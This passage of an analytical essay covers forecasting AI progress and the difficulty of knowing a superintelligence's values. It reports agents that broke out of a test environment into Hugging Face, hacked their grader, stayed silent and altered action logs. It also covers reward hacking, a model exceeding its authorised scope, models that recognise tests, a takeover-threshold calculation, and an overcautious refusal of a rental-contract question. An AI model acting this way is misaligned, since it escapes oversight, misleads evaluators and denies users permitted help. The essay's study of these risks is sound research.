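Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that demands an exact answer gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models improved gradually. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

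All-or-nothing scoring matters most on long tasks, because the chances of getting each step right multiply, as in Barak and Edelman's argument about training. If a task has 30 steps and one mistake ruins the result, improving a model's accuracy at each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of success from about 4% to 74%. Wei and Schaeffer could both be right about such a model, because it improves steadily at each step but goes from nearly useless to fairly reliable for someone who needs the whole task done.

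Schaeffer's finding makes forecasting easier in principle, since a forecaster could measure how often models get each step right and extend that trend. But the forecast would have to be very precise, because a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 40% of the 30-step tasks, and at 98% it completes 55%. The forecaster also has to know what the steps are, which is realistic for addition but not for breaking into a well-defended company. And a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better than these figures imply.

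### Forecasting test scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gathered existing data on how a model's loss relates to its scores on particular tasks. The scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. One reason may be the training data, since different data can produce different abilities for the same computing power (*Capability Salience Vector*, 2025).

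Newer methods are more accurate. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for both the computing power used to train a model and the amount of text the model receives with each question. Its predictions were accurate for two sizes of the model Llama 2. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) drops the assumption that one type of curve fits every task, because some abilities level off or get worse as models grow. It trains a neural network to extrapolate from a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its predictions across 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. The method also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

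An average error of two points is impressive, but these methods forecast scores on existing tests, so they can't cover an ability nobody has thought to test. They also can't anticipate a new way of training, and much of the progress in 2025 came from one. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes how developers trained models to reason through problems with checkable answers. Between January and October, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25%, largely without bigger training runs, so a forecast based only on their size would have missed most of the gain.

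### How long a task can AI finish?

METR tries to measure something closer to useful work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR mostly pays professionals to do the tasks, has AI agents attempt them too, and fits a curve to each agent's results. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the task's length t, so we can write it as

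$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that k is about 0.58. If the curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes. This is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't report horizons at very high success rates because it would need many more short tasks.

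A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After adding tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Faisal reports a figure of 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update. These differences compound when the trends are extended. The table starts from a horizon of one working week, about where the best models are now, and assumes 40-hour weeks and 2,000-hour years.

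| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 working weeks |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 2 working years |
| 89 days | 17 times | 6 working years |

METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted the older data much better than a straight line did, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this newer kind of training takes up a large share of computing power. Growth apparently hadn't slowed by November 2026, at least on tasks that a computer can mark.

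### Forecasts that were too low

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Her Planned Obsolescence post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. She then guessed that the best time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

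METR's November figure of about a working week is near the top of Cotra's first range and less than half of her second guess. The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks again and the year isn't over. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on the trend since 2019. Her post also contains a better forecast of 43 hours, based on the faster trend since 2024. A simple extrapolation would have been nearly right, but she would have needed to know which years to use.

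Scores on other tests have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and human testers can solve nearly all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard set-up. If scoring well depends on long chains of correct decisions, forecasters could learn little from a score near zero about how close the models were to passing.

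The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, concluded in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) notes that prominent claims about what AI can't do have often quickly proved wrong. He concludes only that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations. That seems right, although past underestimates don't show that every ambitious forecast is now reliable.

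### Forecasts that were too high

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. They later graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside AI companies to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are much too high. He estimates that agents doing real research work succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart predict task lengths 33 to 41 times as long. The *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

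Part of this gap was predictable. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows it may be up to ten times as fast. After allowing for that, the extrapolations and the companies' data still differ by a factor of three or four. The 80% standard is also demanding. OpenAI reports that its agents' success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Success also varied widely by kind of work, and agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. Naam is right that completing week-long tasks on METR's tests doesn't mean completing week-long tasks at a company, but agents are improving quickly at real work too.

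Forecasters on prediction markets and forecasting sites have also moved some dates back. Metaculus has a question on when a single system will pass a set of tests for what it calls "weakly general" AI. For much of 2023 and 2024 the median answer was some time in 2026, but by July 2026 it was August 2028. The tests include a strict Turing test and an old video game, and somebody has to put one system through all of them. The later date may reflect that requirement more than how capable the best models are.

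By one measure, though, AI has sped up AI research more than some forecasts predicted. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the company's index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

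The finding is less certain than the interval suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that faster growth in spending may explain much of the acceleration. So *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress on the measures its authors graded and on real tasks, but may have underestimated it on the measure that would matter most for an intelligence explosion.

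### Tests that stop working

To measure a model's limits, a test needs tasks that the model can't do. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration early in the year might be real or a statistical artefact.

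People had completed only five of those 19 tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimated the human times for the other 14. METR first put the model's horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after finding a mistake in its analysis. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November update, which uses longer and more open-ended tasks.

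Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. An agent may exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, as some of the agents at Paglieri's simulated conference did. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs, and rescores them where necessary. Suppose that in six runs an agent succeeds honestly three times, cheats twice and fails once. It scores 83% if the cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 75% if METR discards those runs. None of these figures shows whether the agent could have done the task honestly in the runs where it cheated.

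The software around a model also affects what it can do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a different one on the same day. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the second set-up let the model keep its own reasoning between moves. The standard set-up discards that reasoning so that different companies' models can be compared on equal terms.

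The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with the models of March, but the higher score is more relevant to concerns about what Astra could do in the world, because its users won't restrict it to make a comparison fair. Someone who had forecast the model perfectly but not the set-up could have missed the score by 37 points. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' caution that these closed, rule-bound puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

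Most tests also measure only skills that are easy to check. In METR's newer tasks, according to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research direction is another skill that is hard to check. This difficulty makes it harder for developers to train models on such work and for evaluators to test it, so benchmarks made up of easily checked tasks probably overstate how evenly AI is improving.

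### From a working week to a superintelligence

DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence involves hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work. Taking the low end, 100,000 person-years is 200 million hours. To get there from a 40-hour week, the time horizon would have to double about 22 times:

$$n=\log_2\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{40}\approx 22$$

At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about six and a half years. At seven months, it would take about 13.

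Either answer extends the trend far beyond the data. By Lee's figures, GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds, so it took about 12 doublings to reach tasks that take a working week. Reaching the threshold would take nearly twice that many more. Researchers also couldn't time people on the later tasks, since the longest would take one person 100,000 years.

The estimate is also very sensitive to changes in pace, which matters because AI may speed up its own development. If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total is

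$$T=D\,\frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}$$

With D at 3.6 months and n at 22, the total is six and a half years if every doubling takes the same time. It falls to less than three years if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last (r = 0.9), and rises to 21 years if each is 10% longer (r = 1.1). Today's measurements are far too noisy to distinguish between these cases.

Forecasting from computing power has the same difficulty. Genewein and colleagues multiply the growth in hardware performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", which they think has grown about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. If each tenfold increase improves ability by the same amount, AI would improve by ten times that amount. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, AI would become ten billion times as capable, though it is unclear what that would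 mean. Genewein and colleagues think the actual improvement could fall anywhere between these, and warn that a median forecast may not help much with decisions when uncertainty grows this fast.

Cotra gives another reason to distrust the long extrapolation. A month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks, which a team can divide up. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by assigning the pieces to copies of itself, and its time horizon could rise sharply without any major new ability. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A hard mathematical conjecture may not divide at all.

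Outsiders also work from old information. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and the acceleration METR found is much less clear without them. People inside a company can test its next model before anyone else knows it exists, so their short-range forecasts are better than the public's, but they still have no data from a superintelligence. A system could also become dangerous at hacking or weapons research long before it passed DeepMind's threshold, so even a correct forecast of when superintelligence will arrive might not warn people in time.

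## Can the values of a future superintelligence be known in advance?

Predicting what a superintelligence would choose to do requires knowing its values as well as its capabilities. Developers can't write values into a model directly, so they train it, watch how it behaves and try to infer what it will pursue in other situations.

### How training shapes values

A language model first learns to predict human writing. Developers then have it attempt tasks, and a person or a program scores each attempt. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The score depends on what the model did, regardless of why it did it.

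Suppose that honest answers always score best in training. A model that aims to be honest (A) and a model that aims to get high scores (B) will then behave in the same way, b. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two aims once somebody has seen this behaviour:

$$\frac{P(A\mid b)}{P(B\mid b)}=\frac{P(b\mid A)}{P(b\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Both aims are certain to lead to b, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the good behaviour doesn't change the odds. The odds still depend on how readily training produces each aim, which is the subject of most of the argument about AI values.

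For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made this mistake much rarer.

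A little correction can therefore help a lot if developers know which two aims they have to tell apart, but with a language model they often don't. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), today's training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training models on human feedback, says that penalising cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. That makes sense, because a penalty applies only to cheating that a grader detects, and undetected cheating still earns a high score.

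### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in the way evolution did, if we think of evolution as trying to make people have descendants. Sugar and fat helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so natural selection led people to like both. Before supermarkets, people who ate what they liked mostly ate what kept them alive. As *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes the argument, people now crave ice cream and Doritos, which do little for their survival. An AI trained to be helpful and honest might similarly have strange goals that only become visible when it has new options.

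If the analogy holds, nobody can say in advance what goals a superintelligence will have, just as nobody watching early humans would have predicted ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only that keeping people around won't be the best way for it to achieve those goals.

Kraus objects that no engineer oversaw evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, check its progress, try out clever test cases and make changes. They also need to sell useful products and obey the law. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that evolution could shape human minds only indirectly, through genes that build a brain, which then learns for itself. Training, they note, directly adjusts the parameters that produce the AI's behaviour.

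These large differences make evolution a poor guide to how often training will fail. But developers can correct only the faults they notice. An engineer checking on people 50,000 years ago would have seen them eating fruit and honey and found no fault to correct.

### Counting the goals that fit

A more abstract argument for pessimism is that a huge number of goals would produce good behaviour in training, but developers want only a few of them, so an AI that behaves well in training probably has a goal they don't want.

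Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Imagine a network that has to learn a yes-or-no rule about strings of ten binary digits. There are 1,024 such strings, and the network sees the answers for 900 of them. The answers for the other 124 could follow any pattern, so the number of rules that fit what it has seen is

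$$2^{124}\approx 2\times10^{37}$$

Many rules can fit the strings a network was trained on, but only one of them is the right rule. If training picked evenly among them, the network would do no better than chance on strings it hadn't seen. In practice, networks often learn simple rules of this kind very well, so training clearly doesn't pick evenly. Belrose and Pope also think that human writing is so full of human values that a model learns them early.

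Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that one should count parameter settings instead of rules. Far more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, which would explain why networks learn so well. But people can still disagree about which aims are simple. "Get a high score" might be simpler than "be honest and kind even when nobody is checking." And a model that has read a great deal about human values understands them but does not necessarily share them.

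Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals is almost no evidence about which one an AI will have. Finding out what training favours takes experiments. They haven't shown that training favours the intended goal in situations unlike any in training, since the network in the example only had to handle more strings of the same kind.

### Do larger models have steadier preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have anything like consistent values. They used 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving somebody's life, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they preferred. They then tried to give each outcome x an average value μ and a spread σ for which

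$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other. If a model chose at random or had circular preferences, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, no set of distinct values would fit its answers well.

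The higher a model scored on general knowledge tests, the better a consistent set of values fitted its choices, and circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest models. Those models also tended to choose the outcomes they valued most when answering more open questions. No developer would have asked for some of these values. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

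This gives some hope of measuring a model's values once it exists. But the models were answering a questionnaire, and the wording of a question can change the answer. A model's answers also may not match how it behaves.

### A little bad code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in Nature, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training on one task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes without warning them, then asked it about subjects other than code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. On a broader set of questions, the trained model's rate was about 6%. The newer GPT-4.1, after the same training, reached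 about 50% on the eight selected questions.

A comparison model was trained on the same code, but in its examples the user asked for insecure code for a security class. This model showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour. The model that did misbehave seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user, which fits Amodei's view that training selects among characters found in human writing.

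The Financial Express article "AI could kill all humans" describes a similar finding at Anthropic. A model trained in an environment where it could exploit flaws in the scoring later engaged in much more serious misconduct in simulated security tests.

Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. That is a bad sign for prediction, because the team were specialists who knew exactly what was in the training data. But the effect is easier to undo than to predict, as researchers at OpenAI later found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's good behaviour.

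### Steady wrong aims or a mess?

An AI that consistently pursues the wrong aim is much more dangerous than one that blunders about. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured which of these today's failures resemble. They ran models many times on the same tasks and divided the errors into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from run to run:

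$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Suppose one model always fails the same 20 tasks out of 100, and another fails each task one time in five. Both are wrong 20% of the time. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the first model has no variance, so its incoherence is 0. The second has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so its incoherence is 80%.

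On all the tasks, which included science questions, programming and questions about safety, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no better and sometimes worse. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to be more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

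This seems to conflict with Mazeika's finding that larger models have more coherent preferences. The results differ partly because Mazeika asked for short answers, while Hägele looked at long attempts, in which small deviations can add up. A model may also have coherent preferences but pursue them badly.

Incoherence is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. And tasks that are hard for today's models might be easy for a superintelligence, which would make its failures more consistent, going by Hägele's results on easy tasks. The finding is good news about the next few models, but it is much less informative about a system that finds most tasks easy.

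Betley's result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of either study. The model trained on insecure code gave mostly fine answers, so its behaviour wasn't steady, but its bad answers shared a recognisable theme, so it wasn't random either. If training on 6,000 examples can shift a model's values that much, even a careful measurement of its preferences may be out of date after the next round of training.

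### What OpenAI didn't foresee

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in what was meant to be an isolated environment. Shapshak (2026) reports in *AI safety warnings finally heard* that 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and tried to hack the program that graded them. METR investigated and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

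People could have guessed roughly what the agents would want, because researchers had warned for years that training on scores might produce systems that care about scores. But OpenAI evidently didn't expect its agents to go as far as attacking another company over scores, or it would have isolated them better.

The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future* points out that none of the agents alerted a human and some tried to alter the record of their actions. But at Paglieri's simulated conference, some agents had reported the cheats. Anyone who had predicted from that experiment that whistleblowers would speak up in July would have been wrong.

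It is less clear how much the incident shows about a superintelligence. Christiano and Wiblin argue that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) warns against extrapolating from an unusual test with reduced safeguards. That is a fair warning about estimating how often this would happen in ordinary use, especially since the test itself encouraged hacking. But reduced safeguards don't explain why the agents focused so much on the scoring. The attack also counts against the expectation that AI failures will be incoherent, since hundreds of agents kept up a shared effort towards something nobody had asked for.

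OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This is partly reassuring because the tests caught the problem before the public got the model. But OpenAI discovered it only after building the model, which it had presumably expected to be able to release. Testing a model after building it may be too late for a superintelligence, which could do harm during the tests, as the agents in July did. GPT-6.1 Astra also showed the problem during testing, but a model that behaved badly only afterwards would have passed.

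### Repairing known failures

There is also evidence that developers can correct bad values once they find them. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do alignment research, had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued, in Kraus's account, that an AI able to discover useful ways to align a superintelligence would be too smart and dangerous to trust. They also claimed that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

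Chen's result counts somewhat against the idea that AI can't do useful alignment work until it is dangerous. Ten successes out of ten is still a small sample. The lowest success rate p that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time is given by

$$p^{10}=0.05,\qquad p\approx0.74$$

so the true rate could be about 74% even if the ten were a random sample of all alignment failures. They could hardly be that, because researchers can target only failures they already know about. Mitigating a failure may also make it rarer without ending it, which is fine for a chatbot's bad habits but not for an attempt to seize power.

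Researchers can look for unfamiliar failures by creating some on purpose. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains how researchers build misaligned models to see how easily misalignment arises and which remedies work. Hubinger says such models provide a "testing ground for iteration." This is a sensible way to improve the remedies, though a fault introduced on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

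People's attention is another limit. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic had to freeze and overhaul part of its training system after finding that it was adding new environments faster than it could check them. Automated researchers might help if people check their work.

Researchers can be both hopeful and frightened about the problem. Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorem was discussed earlier, estimates about a one-in-three chance that AI causes extinction or derails civilisation. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he calls this an intuitive judgement and still considers trustworthy AI a solvable scientific problem. In NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, he says researchers don't yet know how to embed priorities in AI reliably. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. But he wrote in September that Anthropic has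 no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to develop one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

### Does evidence from weaker models carry over?

Hubinger's two statements are consistent only if aligning a superintelligence is a different problem from aligning today's models. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, now works at Resolution, a research organisation trying to align superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He uses this number, which he doesn't claim is precise, to express that several basic disputes are unresolved, and he expects them to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

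In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving explains why more data from today's models may not settle these questions. People can still judge and correct much of what these models do. As models surpass human level, people will be less and less able to do this, so the models will have to supervise themselves and their successors. Irving calls this a "phase shift" and says that all existing data comes from before it.

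His example is a program that learns Go by playing against an opponent of fixed strength. It soon finds tricks that beat that opponent, picks up bad habits and then loses badly to a strong player. A model that is better than its human judges might likewise learn what convinces them instead of what is true.

One proposed remedy is to have two AIs debate before a human judge, in the hope that the honest one can expose the other's mistakes. Irving describes experiments by Beth Barnes at OpenAI in which people played all the parts and argued about physics problems. Some dishonest debaters won with arguments so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the judge had no reason to believe it. Today's models can't keep up a debate for more than a few turns, so researchers can't observe how a debate between superhuman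 AIs would go.

Amodei took the opposite view when he and Irving worked together at OpenAI. Irving recalls sketching the disagreement on a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would generalise to more good behaviour as it grew. Irving was less confident, and his doubts grew while he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Sparrow had learned not to be racist when answering factual questions, but after the team taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

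Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and better models are probably more reliable at extending a rule about answers to cover poems. Irving replies that Claude Fable recently misidentified his question about a rental contract as a cyberattack. This is weak evidence, because an overcautious refusal is a much smaller failure than a bad goal, and a separate safety filter may have caused it.

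The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that models won't learn to attempt a world takeover, because developers will mostly train them on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for one to pay off. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A plan lasting several years might take a week to write, followed by many steps that each take less than a week. He seems right that week-long tasks could teach all the necessary skills. But Shah's argument is about which goals a model learns, and a model could learn the skills to carry out a plan without learning to pursue it.

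### Models that recognise a test

Tests can reveal values only if the AI behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Suppose that an AI with bad aims would misbehave in 30% of tests, and one with good aims never would. By Bayes' rule, ten clean tests multiply the odds in favour of good aims by

$$\frac{1}{0.7^{10}}\approx35$$

Now suppose that the badly behaved kind recognises nine tests out of ten and is careful in those. It then misbehaves in only 3% of tests, and ten clean results multiply the odds by

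$$\frac{1}{0.97^{10}}\approx1.4$$

which is hardly worth the trouble. If it recognised every test, clean results would be worthless.

Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, though it won't necessarily do so. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Irving thinks an AI would need four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, coordination with other agents and concealing its thoughts. Irving reportedly thinks concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models.

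### Options that earlier models lacked

A stronger AI might also behave differently without hiding anything, because it can do things its predecessors couldn't. Take again an AI that weighs its chance p of seizing control against the cost of failure. With a gain G of 50, a loss L of 100 and a reluctance D of 10, it makes the attempt only if

$$p>\frac{L+D}{G+L}=\frac{110}{150}\approx0.73$$

It would cooperate when its chance of success was 10%, 40% or 70%, then turn on people at 75%, even though its values had not changed. A long record of good behaviour would therefore be consistent with either a low or a high D.

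Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to be a point of no return. Without such a divide, people could learn from each generation and use it to help align the next. He also thinks cheap models could monitor stronger ones for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment techniques that worked on weaker AIs should not be expected to work on the first truly dangerous ones, just as a spacecraft should not be expected to survive near Mars merely because it passed its tests on Earth.

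*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against a review by Clara Collier, argues that even without a sudden jump in capability, people would have no experience with an AI that could take over until they met one. Slow progress would give them practice and valuable lessons, but a weak AI that tries to take over and fails is different from one that could succeed. A weak AI might not even think about takeover, because doing so wouldn't gain it anything.

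The threshold calculation supports this reply, since smooth progress in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. But it also shows that the reply assumes the AI, and every other model with similar aims, will estimate its own chances well and wait patiently. An impatient or overconfident model would attack too early and expose the others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed little patience, and people learned a good deal from catching them. Kraus's step-by-step approach could work if there are many such early failures and developers treat them as warnings about the models' aims, rather than just repairing each fault.

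*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that takeover is plausible but that a probability above 98% isn't justified. That seems right. Such confidence would require knowing that good behaviour fails to carry over, and nobody has data on that either. Irving himself accepts that the companies' plans could work. If a model is close enough to good when it starts supervising itself, each round of training might pull it closer, whereas a model that starts slightly too far off might drift further away. Nobody knows how close it has to be. The companies also disagree on what to aim for, since by Irving's account Anthropic tries to give its models a good character with a few hard rules, while OpenAI relies on more rules and more deference to people.

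Irving suggests two ways to learn about superintelligence before it exists, besides studying the best current models. Researchers could design small experiments around an obstacle they expect to meet later, as Barnes's debates did almost by chance. They could also write a mathematical model of an AI with superhuman abilities and try to prove that a method of supervision works on it, though a simplified model might leave out whatever goes wrong in reality. Irving says none of the methods currently in use has such a proof, even in a toy setting.
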